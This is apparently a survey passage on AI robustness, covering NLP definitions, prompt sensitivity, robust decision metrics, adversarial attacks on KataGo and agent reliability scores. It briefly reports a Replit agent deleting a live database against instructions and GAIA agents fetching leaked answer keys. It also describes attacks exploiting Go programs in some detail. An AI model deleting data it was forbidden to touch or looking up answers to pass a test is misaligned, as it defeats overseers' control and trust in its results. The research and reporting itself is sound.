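La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose semantic robustness, which replaces the distance with a linguistic rule. The rule takes a text and generates a set of new ones. If *p* is the model's usual performance on the task and *p*′ is its performance on the new texts, the model is semantically robust to the rule when

average of *p*′ ≥ *p* − τ

where τ is the tolerance. All the new texts must still belong to the task, so a recipe for risotto would not count as a film review.

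Their main example is a rule for negation. From "the movie was good" it generates "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label changes to "negative", so a program that keeps its old answer is wrong, even though the image definition would count that as success. The new definition can handle negation because it is based on performance rather than on an unchanged prediction.

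To test this, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 small networks of each of four designs on labelled film reviews. They also adapted BERT, a larger model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. They then filled in templates to make sentences such as "This horror movie is not very boring", which is positive, and sentences that mix praise and criticism but have a clear overall verdict.

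| Model | Ordinary reviews | Negation | Mixed praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90% | 40% | 47% |
| Convolutional | 91% | 40% | 50% |
| LSTM | 91% | 48% | 51% |
| Self-attention | 90% | 48% | 55% |
| BERT | 90% | 79% | 70% |

On negation, the small networks scored below the roughly 50 per cent that guessing would give, as one would expect if they reacted to "boring" and ignored "not". BERT did far better on negation, but this difference did not show in the scores on ordinary reviews.

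Training for continuous robustness hardly helped. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used interval bound propagation, which trains a network against the worst result that any point within ε of an input could produce. The fully connected networks scored 39 or 42 per cent on negation afterwards, depending on ε, and their score on mixed reviews fell from 47 to below 30 per cent. The convolutional networks improved on negation, but only to about the level of guessing. Adding negated sentences to the training data worked better for some designs, and raised the LSTM networks' score from 48 to 64 per cent.

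The templates probably exaggerate the problem. The fully connected networks scored 63 per cent on negated sentences that experts had collected, compared with 40 per cent on the templates. Some of the drop on the templates must therefore come from something other than negation, perhaps their unusual style. Also, a network that never learned what "not" does lacks a skill, which is different from losing one when conditions change.

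### Accuracy on a second distribution

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, offer a broader definition. A model learns from inputs and correct answers drawn from a distribution *D*, and the tester measures its accuracy on a different distribution *D*′:

average over (*x*′, *y*′) in *D*′ of [*f*(*x*′) = *y*′]

The bracket equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues call the resulting average robust accuracy, though for images that name refers to a worst-case measure. *D*′ may contain altered texts or naturally different ones, such as texts in another dialect. Each new input has its own correct answer *y*′, so the definition covers changes that can alter the answer, such as negation. It also covers changes that alter a text's meaning but not the answer, such as adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage used for question answering.

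This works when the possible answers form a fixed list. But a report can have many good summaries, and hardly any will match the tester's *y*′ word for word. The tester then needs a reliable way to judge whether two texts agree, and Wang and colleagues point out that the field lacked one. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) require a language model to stay accurate and consistent however users phrase their questions. Their formula includes a distance between the model's results before and after a change, so applying it to open-ended answers raises the same problem of finding a measure that reflects meaning.

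### Early results on prompt sensitivity

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model. Prompt sensitivity is the change in the model's answers or scores when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the early measurements. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed which models performed best.

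Larger models were not necessarily more robust to changes of wording. Cao and colleagues found that scores varied slightly more between prompts for the largest Llama 2 chat model (70 billion parameters) than for the smallest (7 billion). The larger model scored 45 points lower with its worst prompts than with its best. The figures of 76 and 45 points are extremes, and the models are now old.

### Faults in the marking

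Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that many of these errors came from the way responses were marked. Testers often use programs to mark them. Some programs search the response for an answer in a fixed format, and others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and take the highest. A correct answer in an unexpected form can therefore get no credit, and a new prompt can easily change the form.

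Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the answers in the usual way and then again with a second language model, which judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a model called Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the usual marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which must be an error, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

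They also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping two that are next to each other lowers it from 1 to 0.8. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from about 0.3 with the usual marking to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order still depended heavily on the template. On mathematics problems it was 0.96 with both methods, because the usual marking program already recognised equivalent expressions.

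Better marking removes most of the variation in total scores between prompts, but many individual answers still depend on the prompt. Hua and colleagues go further and conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of the marking, but their own check by human markers supports only the weaker conclusion. The markers judged answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, and 48 per cent of those from GPQA, some templates led to right answers and others to wrong ones.

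### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes, including typing errors, extra symbols and added context. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typing errors, spacing, missing words | Symbols added at both ends | Added context | Paraphrase |
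|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest loss, 21.6 points, came from putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. The program gave every word a 50 per cent chance of a typing error, and few users make that many. A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, which happens easily when scores are close. Two of the six were less than two points apart on the original prompts.

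Romanou and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each:

| Question | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 100% |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 50% |
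| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 50% |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% |

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of such a set is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of ones. Half of all 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The result never changes within questions 1 and 4, so their variance is zero. Within questions 2 and 3 the variance is 0.25. The average over the four questions, 0.125, is the part of the variance due to the prompt. The other 0.125 comes from the differences between the questions' shares of right answers, and reflects difficulty. The brittleness score is the prompt's part of the total, 0.125 ÷ 0.25, or 50 per cent. Accuracy is also 50 per cent in every column, so a tester who compared only the accuracies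 would find no sensitivity to the prompt.

For most of the open models, the prompt accounted for about half of the variance. For the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it accounted for more than a quarter. These figures are shares of the variance, not of the answers. A much better model that got 99 of 100 questions right in every version, and the last one right in half of them, would also have a brittleness score of about 50 per cent, although its answers would be almost perfectly stable.

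Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. Some models can give different answers to the same prompt, and this variation is included in the measured effect of wording, so the scores are upper bounds on that effect. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores.

Most of the tests ask for a letter as the answer, but Romanou and colleagues also tried two tasks with longer answers. In a programming test, models copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r", which cannot run even if the logic is right. On mathematics problems, Qwen 3 32B lost a lot of accuracy when symbols surrounded the prompt, while Llama 3.3 70B was fairly stable and sometimes improved.

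### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly tested different changes. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the answer format, but did not add typing errors or stray symbols. The closest change in Brittlebench is paraphrasing, which lowered scores little or not at all for every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation, so the new wording may have little to do with its loss on paraphrases.

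The objection about marking still applies to Brittlebench's most dramatic result. Its marking program accepts a letter only if the model puts it between two answer tags. When the prompt included worked examples, the added quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7 per cent. Guessing would have scored more than 20 per cent, so the model must often have failed to give a letter in the required form. The same problem probably explains part of the 21.6-point loss, which came from prompts without worked examples.

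Whether this counts as a real failure depends on who uses the answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to return a diagnosis in a field named "answer". After the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". A doctor would not mind, but a hospital's software might fail to find the diagnosis. Hua and colleagues measured whether the content was right, which is appropriate when a doctor reads the answer, while the stricter marking in Brittlebench is more appropriate when software processes it.

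Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that a language model's total score, like the X-ray program's accuracy, can stay about the same while many answers change. They paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave them to 13 models with random variation in the answers switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 per cent on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems and 89.7 per cent on average over all wordings. But it answered 15 per cent of the problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. For the smallest model, the share was 48 per cent.

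They recommend reporting two further scores. The strict score is the share of questions for which the model gets every wording right, and the generous score is the share for which it gets at least one right. In the table of four questions, these are 25 and 75 per cent. The strict score is a worst-case measure, like robust accuracy for images, and it can fall but not rise as a tester adds wordings. Two strict scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same set of wordings.

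A user can't avoid the problem by finding one good wording. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, a template that helped with one example often hurt with another, and the combination of wording and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples. Sadrieh also developed training methods that resolve conflicts between what a model learns from different wordings. These methods nearly halved the variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

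A simpler remedy was less successful. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a factual question before answering it, and report that six of seven models then gave more correct answers. But most of them also gave more wrong answers, because they attempted more questions. Qwen 3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent and its wrong answers from 48 to 76 per cent, which is worse for anyone who relies on them.

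Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. This suggests that newer models should be less sensitive. However, Brittlebench found that when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, it made fewer errors overall, but its average loss from three of the most harmful changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The newest models tested in either study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, so these figures may overstate the sensitivity of the best models of late 2026.

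### Who decides that two wordings mean the same

All these results depend on the rewordings having the same meaning as the originals. If a tester accepts rewordings that change the meaning, a model that correctly reacts to the change will look unstable. A tester who is too strict may keep only rewordings so close to the original that almost any model passes.

Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest cases and found only five failures, including one where splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of a question. Their criterion is practical for multiple-choice tests but very permissive. For example, it would allow a patient's age to change from 72 to 71, as long as the correct diagnosis stayed the same.

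Faghih and colleagues used stricter checks, but human annotators still disagreed with 2 to 8 per cent of the results. On the school mathematics problems, models of very different ability all lost 3 to 7 points on average. Faulty paraphrases could explain part of a loss that small. Faghih and colleagues report that making the checks stricter still did not change their conclusions.

Checking that a rewording preserves meaning is harder in medicine because a single word can reverse a diagnosis. Many automatic checks compare embeddings, and the embeddings of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can be very close. Alkaeed used such a check and acknowledges that it can miss negation. The same study replaces "auscultation" with "stethoscope" as if they were synonyms, although the first means listening to the body and the second is the instrument. A change in a model's answer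 after this substitution would not show a lack of robustness.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully that rewording preserved meaning. They had a language model reword each of 200 medical exam questions in ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three other models then checked whether the original and reworded versions entailed each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The check ran in both directions because "crushing chest pain" entails "chest pain" but not the reverse. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed this check with at least two of the three models.

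Two more language models and a clinician then independently reviewed these 1,776. The language models rejected 23, and the clinician upheld 15 of those rejections, which left 1,761 for the test. When Alkaeed and colleagues gave these to 16 small open models, medical training did not consistently make the models more stable.

The clinician's review is good evidence that the remaining rewordings are sound. But the clinician didn't see the 224 rewordings that the entailment check had rejected. If many of those were valid but unusual, the test's wording is easier than the language of a real clinic. With only one clinician, the study also can't show how often doctors would disagree about a rewording. Alkaeed's other paper lists conflicting diagnoses for "sharp chest pain" and "chest discomfort" as an example of sensitivity to phrasing, but some doctors would consider these different symptoms.

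## Robustness of decisions under uncertainty

People who rely on a system's decisions want a good outcome rather than an unchanged action. In the terms of the general definition, the target is therefore the outcome, and the modifier is the state of the world. For example, if a dam operator released the same amount of water every day, the output would be stable, but the lake would flood the town on its shore in a wet spring.

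A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. A robust policy gives good outcomes even if the world differs from the planner's model of it, though this may require changing the actions taken. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) point out that when planners adapt a policy as the future unfolds, the rule for when and how to adapt it depends on what the planners mean by "robust".

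### Three ways to choose a policy

Planners can often list possible futures without knowing how likely each one is. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, describe several ways to choose a policy in that situation, including these three:

- Maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald, looks only at each policy's lowest payoff. The best policy is the one whose lowest payoff is highest.
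- Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage, compares policies with one another. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much less it pays than the best available policy in that scenario. The best policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest.
- Satisficing, from Herbert Simon, uses a threshold for an acceptable payoff. The best policy is the one that reaches the threshold in the most scenarios.

These rules can disagree completely, even in a very small example:

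| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Scenarios paying at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 12, 5 and 8. Policy B falls short of them by 0, 1 and 3, so its largest regret is 3. The best policy is A by maximin, B by minimax regret, and C by satisficing with a threshold of 7.

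Each rule ignores something a planner might care about. A would still beat B under maximin if B's payoff in the first scenario were 1,000. C would still win under satisficing if it lost 1,000 in the second scenario. The satisficing result also depends on the threshold, since A wins at a threshold of 5 and B at 10.

Under minimax regret, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. Suppose a new policy D has payoffs of 0, 0 and 12 in the three scenarios. Its largest regret is 12, too high for it to be chosen, but it raises the best payoff in the third scenario from 8 to 12. B's largest regret then rises from 3 to 7 while C's stays at 4, so C becomes the best policy.

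McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. A satisficing measure suits a city that only needs to meet its demand for water. A regret measure is more useful if the planners also worry about building expensive plants that turn out to be unnecessary. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the measure should give to bad scenarios.

### How often the measures disagree

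To find out how much the choice matters in practice, McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures on three planning problems:

- In southern Adelaide, they ranked 72 plans for new water supplies, such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, in 125 scenarios.
- At Lake Como in Italy, they ranked 19 policies for releasing water in 28 climate scenarios. Storing more snowmelt for irrigation raises the risk of floods.
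- On the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, they ranked 11 flood protection plans in 3,000 scenarios.

The table shows how often two measures put a pair of plans in the same order, out of all pairs of plans. "Average" is a plan's mean result over all scenarios, and "own-median shortfall" adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios.

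| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and own-median shortfall | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

The low figures for maximin in Adelaide are partly due to ties. In the worst scenario, many of the plans did not meet demand in any year, so maximin ranked them as equal. If another measure ranked one of two tied plans higher, the pair counted as a disagreement, even though maximin had not ranked them in the opposite order.

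The two measures really do conflict on irrigation at Lake Como, where they agreed on only 6 per cent of pairs. A plan scores well on the own-median shortfall if its results are steady, even if they are steadily bad. For flooding, with the same lake and the same 19 policies, the two measures agreed on 97 per cent of pairs. A planner therefore can't assume that two measures will agree on a new problem just because they agreed on an old one.

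The 19 policies came from a 2016 study by Giuliani and Castelletti that compared five measures at Lake Como. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study showed that using a measure that doesn't match the decision-maker's preferences can lead to underestimating how well the system will perform.

These percentages describe the ranking of all plans, so two measures could agree on 95 per cent of pairs and still put different plans first. The comparison also has no figures for satisficing. McPhail and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier work on the choice of plan. Herman and colleagues found that the measure could significantly affect this choice, while Lempert and Collins got similar results from three different approaches.

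### Robust Markov decision processes

Many decisions come in a sequence, and each one affects the options for the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a transition rule *p*, which gives the probability of each possible next state *s*′. In the ordinary version, the planner knows the transition rule.

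In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the theory of a robust version. Here the planner knows only that the true rule belongs to a set *P*(*s*, *a*) of possible rules. The value *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the planner can count on from state *s*:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of *V*(*s*′) under *p*) ]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A computer starts with a guess for every *V*(*s*), calculates the right-hand side, uses the results as the new values and repeats this until the values stop changing. In effect, the update applies maximin at every step. Training image classifiers against the worst allowed change has the same two-part form.

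For example, suppose a factory has a pump that nobody can repair or replace. The owner chooses a speed each month, and later earnings count in full, so γ is 1. The engineers have a best estimate of how likely the pump is to break in a month, and an upper limit:

| Setting | Monthly earnings | Chance of breaking: best estimate | Chance of breaking: upper limit | Total earnings: best estimate | Total earnings: worst case |
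|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 10% | 20% | 100 | 50 |
| Half speed | 6 | 8% | 10% | 75 | 60 |
| Standby | 0.4 | 1% | 1% | 40 | 40 |

A pump with a 10 per cent chance of breaking each month lasts ten months on average, so at full speed it earns 100 in total. Full speed is therefore better under the ordinary calculation. Under the robust calculation, *V* settles at 60 for a working pump, and half speed is better because it is worth 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60, while full speed is worth 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58.

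If the sets are too large, the policy becomes overcautious. Suppose the engineers raise the upper limits to 30 per cent for full speed and 20 per cent for half speed. The worst-case totals fall to 33 for full speed and 30 for half speed, so the robust policy is to leave the pump on standby, which would earn 40 in total. The best estimate for full speed is still 100.

The update can also be overcautious because it takes the worst rule separately for every state and action. Consider a delivery drone that flies to a customer and back. If the sets allow a headwind in either direction, the update applies one both ways, even though a steady wind that slows the drone on the way out would help it on the way back. Researchers call this independence assumption rectangularity. They accept it because it lets them calculate one step at a time, and because finding the best policy without it is computationally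 hard in general.

One remedy is to estimate the sets of possible rules from data, so that the sets shrink as observations accumulate. In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu suggested limiting the number of states in which the true rule may differ from the best estimate. Other methods replace the worst case with an average over the set, or with a result that would be worse under only a small share of the possible rules. All of these methods give up some protection to perform better under likely conditions, so someone still has to decide how much protection to give up.

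### What can change for a learning system

In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Moos and colleagues reviewed robust versions of this in 2022 and sorted them by what changes. For a warehouse robot, the main possibilities are:

- Its observations change, for instance because there is dust on the camera.
- Its actions change, because a worn motor turns the wheels less than the program commands.
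- The dynamics of its surroundings change, because the floor is wet.
- Other players change, because a new robot keeps getting in its way.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests an extreme case in which an attacker makes some of a program's moves unavailable. The programs had learned games, mostly simplified forms of poker, by playing against themselves. Removing well-chosen moves did more damage than removing random ones, and the attacker's advantage grew with the size of the game, from 2.2-fold with 50 states to 4.8-fold with 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover. These games are tiny compared with Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the trend may not continue in much larger games.

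Researchers usually measure robustness to changes of opponent by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a program than perfect play would allow. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It breaks even against an opponent who plays at random. The best opponent always plays paper, winning half the games and losing a quarter, for a net gain of 0.25 per game. Perfect play would allow no gain, so the program's exploitability is 0.25.

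Nobody can calculate the best opponent in a large game, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates exploitability by freezing a policy and training a new opponent against it. By this measure, a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player games. This estimate is a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist. Attack-based tests of image classifiers have the same limitation.

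### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, seemed likely to be robust because it learned by self-play, and in theory an idealised form of self-play arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Raising the number of search steps per move, called visits, makes KataGo stronger, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

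In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The opponents could make only legal moves, but they could query KataGo's network during training and play. The first opponent was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules in use. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

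Wang and colleagues then trained another opponent against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. This one exploited a genuine misjudgement of the board. KataGo would form a large ring of stones and fail to recognise that the opponent could capture it. The opponent's results against KataGo without the passing rule were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
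|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, because a single move at ten million visits takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The opponent loses to human amateurs, so Wang and colleagues had not simply built a stronger program. A Go expert on the team also learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose.

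### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions that occur in the attack. The original opponent then did far worse, winning none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47 per cent of games against that same version at 4,096 visits.

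Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. To define success, they asked whether a program avoids losing blunders that a human would not make, how much computation an attacker needs for training, and whether extra search overcomes the weakness. One of the other defences was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, a different design. Newly trained opponents beat all three:

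| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows describe different opponents, so the benefit of more search can be larger than the table suggests. The opponent that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that another opponent won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits but 27 per cent at 65,536.

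Most of the new opponents still used rings of stones, with variations that a person would find trivial. KataGo's developer also wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that two of the supposedly new attacks were still of the old kind. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general idea. One opponent did find a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

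The attackers needed between 5 and 26 per cent of the computation spent on the defended KataGo programs, but those totals include learning Go in the first place. Within the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. Fixing a known weakness therefore takes little computation compared with finding the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if researchers could generate them with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible tool, MADRID, which looks for situations where a program plays badly and does not need to train an opponent to do so.

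### How far the Go results generalise

Tseng and colleagues consider robustness unusually easy to achieve in Go, because the program is far better than any human, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the whole aim of the game is to play well against all opponents. If robustness fails in Go, they argue, it will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings, such as those where language-model agents work.

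Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable. Self-play may be the reason, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely sees strategies that it wouldn't use. The vision transformer's failure fits this explanation, since that program used a different kind of network but still trained through self-play. However, the cause could also lie in neural networks more generally. Training against a varied population of opponents would be a better test, as would the methods that researchers have used for poker and the board game Stratego. Either way, the results show that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance.

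These win rates date from 2024 or earlier. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way, even after giving them nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports the remark, gives no win rate or program version. The nine stones match the result from 2022, so Ke may have been describing the old weakness rather than a new one.

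A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo by two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game with ordinary good play, avoiding fights and securing territory. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's strength under those conditions, but little evidence about how exploitable it is. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win with conventional play, whereas the expert on Wang's team had exploited KataGo's weakness and won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

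## Robustness and reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. An airline's agent, for example, might look up a customer's booking, search for earlier flights, ask the customer to pick one and then change the booking. Agents act through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a web browser.

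An image classifier receives its whole input at the start, but much of an agent's input depends on what the agent has already done. If an agent searches for flights on the wrong date, every later step uses the wrong flights. Even an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82 per cent of the time if it never corrects a mistake. Conditions can also change in more places. A customer may word a request differently, a database may return its fields in a new order, or a tool may stop responding. Some mistakes are hard to undo. In 2025 an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

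### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention the Replit case as an example of an agent that seemed capable in tests but failed in use. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields judge a system, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same results when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
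- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

An agent can be robust without being reliable. For example, an agent might complete 80 per cent of refund requests regardless of how customers word them or which format the database uses, so its accuracy is robust to those changes. But if it fails on a different 20 per cent of the requests each time it runs, customers cannot rely on it, even when conditions stay the same.

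Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and measure only natural variation and accidental faults.

### How the scores work

The robustness score compares an agent's accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, or 1 if that is larger than 1

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by dividing its success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate. They calculate this ratio separately for tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrased instructions, and then average the three. An agent whose success rate falls from 50 to 45 per cent scores 0.90. An agent whose rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent scores 0.89, although under the changed conditions it still completes 35 more tasks in every 100 than the first agent.

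To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times and record the share of successful runs, *p*:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task that the agent solves 80 per cent of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task it solves half the time scores 0, and a task it always solves or always fails scores 1.

The formula can give different scores to agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60 per cent chance of solving each task scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

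According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The new formula still scores agents too high when there are few runs, because an agent with a 50% chance of success will sometimes succeed or fail every time by luck. With five runs, such an agent would score 0.20 on average instead of 0.

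Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For example, a failure at 90 per cent confidence has a squared gap of 0.81. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters.

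### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA's questions require several steps, such as browsing the web and reading files, and each has one short correct answer. The study used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had already found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

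They describe the following tests:

- They ran each task five times.
- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- They changed formats in the environment. In the airline's database, for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
- A program injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. The most common were timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had made too many requests.
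- After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of its actions for broken rules.

Rabanser and colleagues also had to stop agents from looking up the answers. In many cases, agents had gone straight to a website with a copy of the GAIA answers, which were also in a file the agents could open. Before the final tests, they removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites that had copies.

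### Small gains in reliability

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, had an average accuracy of 16.7 per cent over both benchmarks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, had 80.0 per cent. Overall reliability was 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues call the improvement in reliability over this period small and conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy.

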